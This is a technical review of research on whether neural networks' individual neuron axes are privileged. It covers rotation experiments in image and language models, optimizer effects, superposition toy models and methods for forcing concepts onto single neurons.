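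The two studies disagree mostly because they tested directions differently. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the few images furthest along a direction look alike. They often will for any direction, because images with similar content have similar activations across the whole layer and so tend to rank high together. People are also good at finding a theme in a handful of pictures. Bau and colleagues required a direction to mark the right pixels across the entire dataset for a concept from a list fixed in advance, which is much harder to satisfy by accident. The two tests can give very different results, as with Fong and Vedaldi's train filter, for which the first image of a train ranked 27th.

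The results also conflict less than the conclusions do. A fifth of the concepts still had a detector after the rotation, so some random directions are interpretable even by the stricter standard, and anyone who looks at a few examples may well see some of them. Bau and colleagues also count each concept only once, so if many rotated axes matched "sky", the number of concepts would fall further than the number of interpretable axes. The share of interpretable axes may therefore have fallen by less than 80%, but the drop in concepts is still hard to reconcile with the view that neurons are no more interpretable than random directions.

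### Whether separately trained networks share axes

Most measures of similarity between networks can't detect whether the networks share axes, because rotating one network's activations doesn't change the result. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) designed a measure that does depend on the axes. They show both networks the same images and calculate the correlation r_ij between the activations of neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other. They then find the pairing with the highest average correlation. Neurons can be paired regardless of their order, so neuron 5 in one network may be matched with neuron 90 in the other.

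Pairing neurons is harder when the networks have different numbers of them. The simplest method gives each neuron its best partner and allows partners to be reused, but this makes wide layers look too similar to other layers. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each, no neuron in X is correlated with any in Y, and network Z has six neurons, one copy of each neuron in X and Y. Best-partner matching scores X and Y as each identical to Z, but as unrelated to each other.

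Soft matching avoids this by requiring every neuron to take an equal part. The score is

s = max Σ P_ij r_ij

where P_ij is the share of the total matching that goes to the pair i and j. Each of the N neurons in a network must have shares that add up to 1/N. In the example, every neuron in X has a share of 1/3 to give away, but its copy in Z can accept only 1/6. The other 1/6 must go to an unrelated neuron, so the score is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, which is reasonable given that half of Z has no counterpart in X.

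Khosla and Williams applied the score to small convolutional networks trained from different random starting weights. As they rotated one network's axes, its score with the other fell steadily, in both early and late layers. The same happened when the networks had different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or different training images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The axes therefore converge more than chance would predict. This convergence doesn't show that the axes carry meaning, and Khosla and Williams remark that most hidden neurons have no identifiable meaning.

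Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found axes that were consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision. According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes in these data matched almost as well as the best possible rotation.

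Shared axes might also help networks perform their task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks to match or to avoid the axes of a reference network while learning to classify CIFAR-10 images. Those that matched the axes were more accurate, at every layer the researchers tested. But the soft matching score used to measure the match also depends on how similar the two layers are overall. A network trained to lower the score may lose useful information as well as useful axes, so the experiment doesn't prove that the axes themselves improved accuracy.

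### Evidence against shared axes

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) argue in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that training doesn't lead to one particular set of axes. They paired up the neurons of two separately trained image networks and measured how well the pairs correlated. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed the correlation. Two untrained networks with random weights matched each other better than two trained ones did, except at the narrowest width.

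This is compatible with Khosla and Williams's result, because the two studies used different baselines. Khosla and Williams compared a trained network with a rotated copy of itself, whereas Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones. An untrained network might score highly because its neurons respond to simple properties such as brightness, which would make almost any two neurons correlate. A rotated version would then score highly too, so the high score would be little evidence about the axes. The rotation test controls for this. Brown and colleagues' result is still a useful reminder that an above-chance match can be far from an exact one.

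They also found that networks can't use just any axes. They took a network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated a layer's values just before the nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They then repeated this layer by layer. Accuracy fell substantially, by about as much as if the frozen layers had kept their random initial weights. Bau and colleagues' rotation did not reduce accuracy because the next layer could reverse it exactly. Here the nonlinear function acts on the rotated values and discards different information, so later layers can't undo the rotation. The axes along which the nonlinear function acts therefore matter to the network, even if different networks use them differently.

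### Where activations cluster

A researcher can also test for special axes without labels or a second network, by checking whether activations cluster around them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) compares this to sweeping a spotlight around a dark, dusty room. If dust collects in the corners, the beam lights up more of it each time it passes a corner.

The method takes two axes and rotates a direction through the plane that contains them. At each angle, it measures the share of activation vectors whose cosine with the direction is at least 0.9, which puts them within about 26 degrees of it. It repeats this for other pairs of axes. If the activations cluster around the axes, the share peaks whenever the direction passes an axis. Evenly spread activations would give a share close to zero at every angle. In a layer of 24 neurons, for example, a random vector has less than a one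 in a hundred million chance of lying within 26 degrees of a given direction.

Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and changed the axes of their activation function, the nonlinear function that normally acts on each neuron separately. The function instead acted along axes that differed from the neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered around the function's axes and not the neurons' axes. Before training, they clustered around neither set. So neuron axes seem to be special only because networks usually apply the function to each neuron.

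Clustering of activations around an axis is weaker evidence than a match with labels. Bird acknowledges that clustering suggests the axis represents something, but that finding out what requires splitting the images into meaningful groups. When Bird did this, some neurons responded to only one group, like the hypothetical grandmother cells. However, the networks were very small and trained on digits and CIFAR images, and the clustering was uneven, with almost none for many pairs of axes.

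### Rotating the axes of language models

Language models are a harder case, because nothing in the architecture obviously favours the axes of the residual stream. In November 2026, De Varda and colleagues ran the first direct test of how special these axes are. They tested 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, drawn from six families: GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba. Results were similar for Mamba, even though it isn't a transformer.

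Their matching score measures how well a single axis of the model matches a target, which might be a neuron in another model, a small region of a person's brain, or a human rating. For each target, they find the axis with the highest absolute correlation on one set of sentences or words, then measure its correlation on another set. The second set is essential because, with about 376 sentences and 768 axes, the best axis would have a correlation of about 0.17 with a target of pure noise. On new sentences, this would drop to around zero.

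This is the best-partner matching that Khosla and Williams criticised, and it favours models with more neurons. This bias matters little here because the comparison is between a model and a rotated copy of itself, which has the same number of axes. However, the raw scores for wide and narrow models aren't comparable.

De Varda and colleagues calculated the score for the original axes, for ten random rotations and for partial rotations in between. They also searched for the highest-scoring rotation by starting from the original axes and adjusting them step by step. The original score would equal the random scores if the axes were arbitrary, and the best score if each target had its own axis. It fell between the random and best scores in essentially every comparison, so they call the axes "partially canonical".

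#### Matching other models

The comparison between models used 12 pairs, each including Pythia-160M. The average score was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and every pair scored higher on the original axes. A second Pythia-160M with different random starting weights matched the first better than any other model did, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score by a similar amount.

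For comparison, suppose a layer has 768 independent neurons with equal variance, and each has an exact copy in another model. The score would be 1 on the original axes and about 0.12 after a random rotation. In the real models, rotated axes keep over 90% of the original score. Most of the similarity between single axes therefore doesn't depend on which axes are used, and probably comes from a few broad patterns that affect many neurons at once.

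#### Matching linguistic features

The features covered word endings, grammar and meaning. One test used pairs of invented words in which only one word had a correct ending. Another covered categories, such as whether caterpillars belong with "other insects" or "other gems". The sensory ratings measure how strongly people associate a word with each of six senses, and the emotional ratings measure pleasantness, activation and control. The table gives the average difference between the original and rotated axes, the number of models in which it was positive, and the average score with the best rotation.

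| Feature | Original minus rotated | Models with a positive difference | Score with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The difference was smallest but most consistent for grammar. The average difference was positive for all 12 kinds of grammatical contrast, though it wasn't statistically significant for four of them. The differences seemed larger for word forms, such as irregular verbs and agreement, than for sentence structure, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to.

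#### Matching brain activity

The brain data came from nine people who read 627 sentences in a scanner, over two experiments. De Varda and colleagues matched each small region, or voxel, in the brain's language areas with a single model axis. Rotating the axes lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The correlation fell for all 12 models.

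The correlations are tiny partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the most reliable voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.1 on average. The second experiment's result is less secure than the rest, because it became marginal when de Varda and colleagues counted only positive correlations as matches. They attribute this to the late layers of one GPT-2 model, where all the neurons rise and fall together.

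The original axes come closer to the best rotation here than they do for the other targets. Across all the language voxels in the first experiment, random rotations scored 0.037, the original axes 0.044 and the best rotation 0.057. This puts the original axes about a third of the way from random to best, and the second experiment gives the same fraction. The result may reflect the brain data more than the models, since noise limits how much even the best rotation can gain.

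#### How far the axes are from the best rotation

For linguistic features, the best rotation scores far higher than the original axes. A rotation can point one axis along whatever direction best predicts a label, so in principle its best score for a single label matches that of a linear readout of the whole layer. A large gap therefore means that the layer encodes the feature well but spreads it over many neurons.

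De Varda and colleagues found that one set of axes can suit all 23 of the features they studied, which are labels and ratings. When they fitted a single rotation to all the features together, the scores stayed within 0.015 of those from separate rotations. A layer has hundreds of axes, so a shortage of axes for these 23 features can't explain why the models only partly align them with neurons. But a model also has to encode many other things. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the partial alignment is a compromise between keeping features apart and fitting them all in, but they haven't tested this.

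The original axes also give sparser readouts than rotated axes, as the kurtosis comparison showed for all 12 models. Because the researchers fitted these readouts, this shows where the information is, but it doesn't show that the model's later layers read it from those few neurons.

#### How the effect grows during training

To find out when the difference between original and rotated axes emerges, de Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models through training. Each pair had the same size but different random starting weights. The average difference was 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end. Most of the increase came after about the first 60 billion tokens, and the difference was still growing when training stopped at nearly 300 billion.

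In all but the smallest models, the match between single axes rose early in training, then dropped and only partly recovered, while the advantage over rotated axes slowly grew. Because a raw matching score can fall while this advantage grows, there is reason for caution about Brown and colleagues' comparison of trained and untrained networks.

### What a small difference can show

A difference of 0.02 is enough to reject the claim that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. The difference recurs across model families, kinds of target and depths within the network, and its average is positive in all 32 combinations of target and depth that de Varda and colleagues report. The very low p-values add less evidence than they seem to. With 12 models, the lowest p-value their main test can give is about 0.0005, and it gives this whenever all 12 differences have the same sign, however small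 they are. The 12 comparisons between models also aren't independent, because all of them involve Pythia-160M.

Being a coordinate of the residual stream is not enough reason to interpret a direction, since a random direction would, on average, match another model's neurons almost as well. Anyone who claims to have found a meaningful coordinate should show that it beats the best axis from several random rotations, chosen and tested in the same way. The much higher scores for the best rotation suggest that concept vectors remain the better tool in the residual stream for most purposes.

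The average could also hide a few strongly aligned axes. The average difference would be 0.02 if rotation lowered the match by 0.4 for 5% of the neurons and had no effect on the others, but also if it lowered every match by 0.02. Searching for exceptional coordinates would be worthwhile only in the first case. The high kurtosis of the readout weights weakly suggests that case, but de Varda and colleagues don't report how the difference is distributed over individual neurons.

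It is also unclear how far the numbers apply to current models. The largest model in the study has 3 billion parameters, and the effect was still increasing at the end of Pythia's fairly short training. Larger models trained for longer might have more strongly aligned axes, but nobody seems to have checked.

### Why image networks show a larger effect

De Varda and colleagues suggest that language itself may explain the difference from image networks. One activation vector in a language model has to support word forms, grammar, meaning and reasoning at once, so it may have to mix them more. They point to a parallel in the brain, where the same language areas process both word meanings and sentence structure.

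A simpler explanation is that the studies examined different kinds of layers. The image networks were mostly convolutional, with a nonlinear function applied to each filter separately. The residual stream has no such function. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under idealised conditions a hard enough task forces networks to share axes, but their proof relies on that kind of function. De Varda and colleagues accept that this result doesn't predict special axes in the residual stream, and mention the training algorithm as one possible source of them.

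The kind of layer seems at least as likely a cause as language. In Llama, Arora and colleagues found circuits about a hundred times smaller when they used MLP activations instead of MLP outputs, which suggests that axes matter much more just after a nonlinear function, even within one language model. Applying the same rotation test to a language model's MLP neurons and to a vision transformer's residual stream would distinguish the two explanations. If language is the cause, the effect should be weak in the MLP neurons and strong in the vision transformer. If the kind of layer is the cause, the reverse should hold.

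## What pushes concept directions towards single neurons or away from them

Concept directions align with single neurons mostly where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The usual training algorithm seems to have a similar but weaker effect, even in the residual stream. Superposition works against both, because when a network has more features than neurons, some features must share neurons. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and idealised proofs, so nobody yet knows how much each influence contributes in a large model.

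### Nonlinear functions

Suppose one layer multiplies its input x by a matrix A, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix B, with nothing in between. Rotating the hidden activations by Q and then reversing the rotation doesn't change the output:

(BQ⁻¹)(QA)x = BAx

A network with weights A and B therefore computes the same function as one with weights QA and BQ⁻¹. A concept may lie on one neuron in the first network and be spread over all the neurons in the second, and performance on the task doesn't favor either network.

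A ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, breaks this symmetry. As in the earlier 45-degree example, rotating the activations, applying the ReLU and rotating back gives a different result from applying it directly. The only changes of axes that leave the result the same are reordering the neurons and multiplying them by positive numbers.

This makes the neuron axes special, but it doesn't guarantee that features lie along them. (A feature is any property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.) In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct the list. The features pointed in arbitrary directions when the hidden layer was linear, but many neurons became dedicated to a single feature when the hidden layer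 had a ReLU.

The ReLU didn't help with this task, however. If each neuron had an adjustable constant, training pushed all the activations above zero, where a ReLU does nothing. So Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which does require the ReLU:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Features aligned with neurons here too. A ReLU neuron's output bends only where its input crosses zero, and |x| bends where x crosses zero. If the input mixed x with another feature, the output would bend at the wrong values of x.

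### The training algorithm

The symmetry argument predicts that the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, because every layer reads from and writes to the stream through matrices that could absorb a rotation. In practice, a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates the cause in a model with 200 million parameters.

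Kurtosis here describes the activations on each token, whereas in earlier sections it described a concept vector's weights. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the activations would be roughly normally distributed, and their kurtosis would be about 0 (with 3 subtracted, as before). The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 0 after a random rotation.

Experiments ruled out two explanations for the extreme values, layer normalisation and rounding error. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream in a way that depends slightly on the axes, but the extreme values remained after it was replaced with a version that doesn't depend on them. Rounding error might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates, but rotating a trained model's axes barely changed its loss, and models trained with a random rotation between the residual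 stream and the layers learned just as well. The special axes therefore seem to be a side effect of training that the model doesn't need.

In the models trained with rotations, when all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values appeared along the axes in which the layers stored their weights, not along those of the residual stream. When each layer had its own rotation, the extreme values almost vanished. These results suggested that the cause was Adam, the most common training algorithm for language models, which treats each stored weight separately.

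Adam's path depends on the axes used to describe the weights, unlike that of plain gradient descent. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Adam also divides the change by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 1, gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3 to 1 whichever axes we use, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If we rotated the axes so that the whole gradient lay along one of them, Adam would move along that axis, which would change the original weights in the ratio 3 to 1.

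Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested Adam directly, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had not done. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent. The kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although both models reached the same loss. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps, so the test was practical only for a small model.

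This is strong evidence that Adam causes the extreme values, at least at that scale, but much weaker evidence that it aligns concepts with coordinates. A few huge coordinates would raise the kurtosis even if they represented nothing in particular. Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that features found by sparse autoencoders align with these coordinates, but they do not establish the mechanism.

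De Varda and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how Adam updates the output weights of an MLP. These weights determine how much each MLP neuron contributes to each coordinate of the residual stream, and Adam scales the update of each weight separately. If a coordinate ends up getting most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it will respond to much the same things as they do. This would fit the finding that the native axes of the residual stream have almost no advantage before training and gradually gain one, but nobody has tested the explanation.

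Models trained with Muon, a newer training algorithm, could help test whether Adam is responsible for the special axes. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon adjusts step sizes along directions of the whole gradient matrix instead of weight by weight, and that a version of it was used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Rotating the axes of a weight matrix only rotates Muon's update, so if Adam is responsible for the special axes, they should be weaker in models trained with Muon. The comparison would be imperfect because developers usually still train embeddings and some other parameters with Adam.

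### The difficulty of the task

Contravariance theory, which Yamins and Nayebi formalised in August 2026, starts from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Two networks that solve the same hard task should therefore resemble each other, perhaps down to their individual neurons.

In this theory, two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns the activations of one into those of the other. They are strongly aligned if each neuron in one layer matches a single neuron in the other, apart from scale. Weak alignment doesn't depend on the neuron axes, so it should be much easier to achieve. The main theorem gives conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment.

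The proof for ReLU networks uses the bends in the function, which occur where neurons cross zero. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned just before a ReLU and again at the next layer. A linear map can't create or remove a bend, so wherever a neuron crossing zero bends the next layer's activations in one network, the next layer's activations in the other must bend for the same inputs. The second network must therefore have a neuron that crosses zero for those inputs, which makes it a scaled copy of the first network's neuron.

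The argument covers only the neurons that the task uses. A neuron counts as used if the inputs take it across zero and the next layer gives its output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used neurons with which a layer can reach a given loss. If the layer has d neurons, then

share of matched neurons ≥ m / d

For example, if a layer has 512 neurons and the task can't be solved with fewer than 384 of them, at least 75% must have a match. If the task is easy and needs only 20, the theorem guarantees a match for about 4%.

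A second theorem explains why networks might be weakly aligned to begin with. If two networks agree at the last layer and every layer is minimal (has no redundant neurons), the agreement spreads backwards through earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. AlexNet-like networks trained from different random starts provide some support for it. Before each nonlinear function, a linear map can nearly match one network's activations to the other's. The match is worse after the function, then close again at the next layer.

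It is unclear whether real networks meet these conditions. Nobody has measured m for a large network. Yamins and Nayebi argue that it is probably not tiny compared with the width of the layer, because models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the extra neurons are useful. But a layer can use most of its neurons and still contain redundant ones. For example, dozens of neurons in one Pythia layer can detect the same compound word. The proof of zippering also excludes a set of exceptional weights. Random weights would fall into this set with probability zero, but training doesn't choose weights at random.

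Even if the conditions hold, the theory predicts only that neurons recur across networks, not that they match human concepts.

For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that the argument holds inside the MLP and attention layers but not in the residual stream. They use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found no special axes in vision transformers. Their finding supports the view that alignment in language models is weak because of the layer type, not because of language itself. The small advantage of the native axes in the residual stream must have another cause, such as the Adam optimizer.

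### The cost of activity

Neurons in the brain can't have negative firing rates, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that these two constraints together can favour neurons that each respond to one thing.

Suppose two independent factors, such as an object's size and its brightness, each vary between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents only size needs a constant of 1 added to its activation to stay above zero. Now consider a neuron that mixes them:

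0.8 × size − 0.6 × brightness

The mixed neuron's lowest value is −1.4, so it needs a constant of 1.4 to keep its activation from going negative. Both neurons vary equally, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But if each factor is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, the average squared activation, used here to measure energy, is 1.33 for the size neuron and 2.29 for the mixed one. The mixed neuron uses more energy because its constant has to offset the lowest value the two factors can produce together.

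The theorem extends this to any number of independent factors. Among all linear representations with non-negative activations and a fixed total variance, those with the lowest energy have at most one factor per neuron. A second theorem covers networks whose inputs are mixtures of the factors. The published version was wrong as stated, and Whittington and colleagues later corrected it by adding assumptions, including that the activations are a linear function of the factors and that the readout weights have a fixed total size.

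They also tested the idea in trained networks, with penalties on both activity and weights. Small linear networks separated six factors only when all the constraints were present. A penalty that only encouraged sparse activations did not separate them, so the effect of a ReLU here comes from non-negativity rather than from the number of inactive neurons. When the input was a nonlinear function of the factors, only the later layers separated them.

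In the theory, low energy favours monosemantic neurons but not sparse concept vectors. Replacing one neuron with four copies, each at half the activity, leaves the energy unchanged because 4 × ½² = 1. Every neuron still responds to only one factor, but the concept vector's participation ratio rises from 1 to 4.

Concepts don't have to be independent to get separate neurons, which matters because real concepts rarely are. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) showed that separation depends on whether the factors' values are spread widely enough over the possible combinations. In the example, the mixed neuron needs a constant of 1.4 only if the smallest objects are sometimes the brightest. If that combination never occurs, the neuron needs a smaller constant, so mixing becomes more efficient. Two correlated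 factors can still get separate neurons as long as the extreme combinations sometimes occur.

Much of this may not apply to current language models. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, resembles one of the constraints, but ordinary training doesn't penalise activity directly. Many current models also use activation functions that allow large negative values, which removes the reason for adding a constant.

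### Superposition

All the influences so far push features towards neurons. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues shows why a network may nevertheless do better by making features share. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstructs it:

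h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The model can represent one feature and ignore the other, or it can represent both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.6, then h is 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and ReLU(−0.6) = 0, which are both correct. But if the features have values of 0.6 and 0.4, h is only 0.2. The outputs are then 0.2 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4. Sharing the dimension therefore causes errors only when both features are active at once.

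If each feature is active with probability p, both are active with probability p². With equal importance and b = 0, the average loss from sharing is p²/3. Representing only one feature and always guessing the average value of the other gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4.

| How often each feature is active | Loss with one feature ignored | Loss with a shared dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
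| 50% of the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

In this simplified comparison, sharing is better if the features are active less than 57% of the time. For features active 1% of the time, sharing reduces the loss by a factor of about 100.

The best choice also depends on the features' relative importance. If both features are active 10% of the time, it is best for them to share the dimension as long as the second is between about 0.06 and 17.5 times as important as the first. Below that range, the model does better to ignore the second feature, and above it, to give the second feature the dimension to itself. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this problem, they found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them.

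The ReLU at the output is essential. Without it, the first feature's value of 0.6 would produce an output of −0.6 for the second feature. In a linear model, this interference always increases the loss by at least as much as representing the extra feature reduces it, so the model never represents more features than it has dimensions. The same kind of function that makes the neuron axes special in a hidden layer also makes superposition useful.

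Larger toy models behave similarly. One had 20 features and 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, the model represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions. When features were active less often, the less important ones began to share dimensions, and eventually the most important ones did too.

These models have no nonlinear function in the hidden layer, so they can't show what happens to neurons. In the version with a hidden ReLU, ten features and five neurons, the neurons were monosemantic when features were common and became polysemantic as features became rarer. Over part of the range, a single network had both kinds of neuron. If this carries over to real networks, common and important concepts should get their own neurons, while rare ones should share neurons. The compound words in Pythia's early layers fit this pattern, but Elhage and colleagues say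 it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.

### Correlated features

The features in most of these toy models are independent, unlike those of real text or images. In a few experiments with correlated features, Elhage and colleagues found that the model makes their directions perpendicular if there is enough room. With less room, it places the directions close together, and with still less it merges them into one.

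Correlations also make the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment that trained networks with 30 classes in 10 dimensions from ten random starts and compared the angles between classes. The angles in different networks had an average correlation of 0.17 with uncorrelated inputs and 0.88 with correlations across all the inputs. So the data can determine which features share dimensions.

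Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues made a more substantial correction in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (March 2026). They trained the same kind of model on the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of Wikipedia articles, apart from very common ones such as "the". Each word is a feature with value 1 if it occurs in a passage and 0 if it doesn't. They found that interference can help, because related words occur together.

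Suppose the model's output for "Beatles" is only 0.3 when that word is the sole input, but "Lennon" and "McCartney" each add another 0.3. In a passage with all three words, the output is 0.9, close to the correct value of 1. In the real model, the output for "Beatles" alone was nearly useless, but the surrounding words improved the output in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". A negative constant and the ReLU reduced false positives in passages about similar subjects that didn't mention the band.

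This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference takes a vector of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. Storing only the m main patterns of co-occurrence brings that sum down to m. Weight decay therefore favours storing the main patterns, and so does a very narrow hidden layer. One model can use both arrangements. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

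*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference, which affects unrelated features, from structural interference, which reflects real relationships in the data. A neuron that looks polysemantic because it responds to "Beatles", "Lennon" and "Liverpool" could reflect how those words are used rather than a shortage of neurons. A neuron that responds to both "Beatles" and "tax return" would be better evidence of a shortage.

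### Forcing concepts onto neurons

Researchers can also design a network to align concept directions with single neurons. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replaced one of an image network's normalisation layers with a layer that first whitens the activations, making them uncorrelated with equal variance. Rotation preserves both properties, so the layer can use any rotation. During training, the method uses labelled examples to find a rotation that puts, for example, images of beds far along one axis and images of aeroplanes far along another.

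With this kind of alignment, the networks recognised images about as well as before. However, someone has to choose and label the concepts in advance, and a layer can align only as many concepts as it has neurons. The axes must also be uncorrelated, although concepts such as "bed" and "lamp" often occur together.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code without using a list of concepts. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made it hard for training to spread a concept over many coordinates.

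They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string that opens with a double quotation mark should close with a single or a double one. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted Python code about as well.

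In the circuit for quotation marks, one MLP neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has only 12 units and 9 connections. Some, but not all, of its units also have the same single meaning in ordinary code.

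Weight sparsity reduces capability much more than concept whitening does. When the total number of weights was fixed, making more of them zero produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved on both measures, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. As an alternative, they trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones layer by layer, with preliminary success.

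The small circuits may also misrepresent how the models work. A 2026 replication confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the pruning method could produce circuits for behaviour the model didn't have. In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which makes no sense in the sentences used. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. For the sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", the circuit had about 10 units.

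Other circuits solved a real task in the wrong way. The task was to choose "him" or "her" in sentences that mention two people. The full model usually chose correctly even when both people were the same sex, but many of the circuits failed completely on those sentences. The search for circuits had used only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't match the second person. Some units also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

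The replication replaced deleted units with zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. Its results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse weights themselves. But the 16-fold difference was measured with pruning, so it needs to be checked with a method that also tests whether each circuit works the same way as the full model.

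## What the number of neurons says about the complexity of an encoding

A high neuron count is weak evidence that a concept's encoding is complex. A detector that uses two neurons usually takes fewer bits to describe than one that uses two hundred, but the count also depends on how many other concepts share the layer, on the coordinate system, and on whether the concept's label matches a category that the network uses.

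### Why fewer neurons might mean a simpler encoding

Schwalbe describes the number of filters needed to encode a concept as a measure of how interpretable, or disentangled, its representation is, and credits the idea to Fong and Vedaldi. In AlexNet, segmentation scores for objects peaked at 16 filters, while colours needed 128, so by this measure the network encodes objects more simply.

The measure makes sense for researchers, who have less to examine when they check or edit a concept that uses 2 filters rather than 200. A detector with few weights also has less freedom to fit chance patterns in its training examples, so its success is better evidence that the layer encodes the concept. It is less clear that the count measures anything about the concept itself.

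### Sharing filters between concepts

A concept that uses two filters may be no more complex than one that uses a single filter. It may use two only because the layer has too few filters to give each concept its own. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 filters, fewer than the 1,189 concepts in Fong and Vedaldi's classification task, but these form 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 pairs. Even 50 filters would form enough pairs (1,225) to give each concept a different one.

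Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, state the general limit. If every concept has its own set of at most k neurons, out of d in total, then

number of concepts ≤ C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, k)

where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of d. With 256 neurons and at most three per concept, the limit is about 2.8 million concepts.

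This is only an upper limit. Two different sets of neurons might be active on exactly the same inputs, and the bound doesn't imply that individual neurons are monosemantic. Sharing neurons between concepts also makes it harder to tell which concepts are present when there are several at once. Suppose "cat" uses filters 1 and 2, and "grass" uses filters 3 and 4. A picture of a cat on grass activates all four filters, which form six pairs, so up to four absent concepts would seem to be present too. Such codes therefore suit two-word phrases better than BRODEN's overlapping labels, because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token.

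The bound also does not account for how the examples are arranged. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, each neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary, and a set of neurons detects a concept when all of them are active. One neuron is enough only if a single flat boundary can separate the concept's examples from all others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders trained on clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single unit had an F1 score of 0.405, and seven units together reached 0.887.

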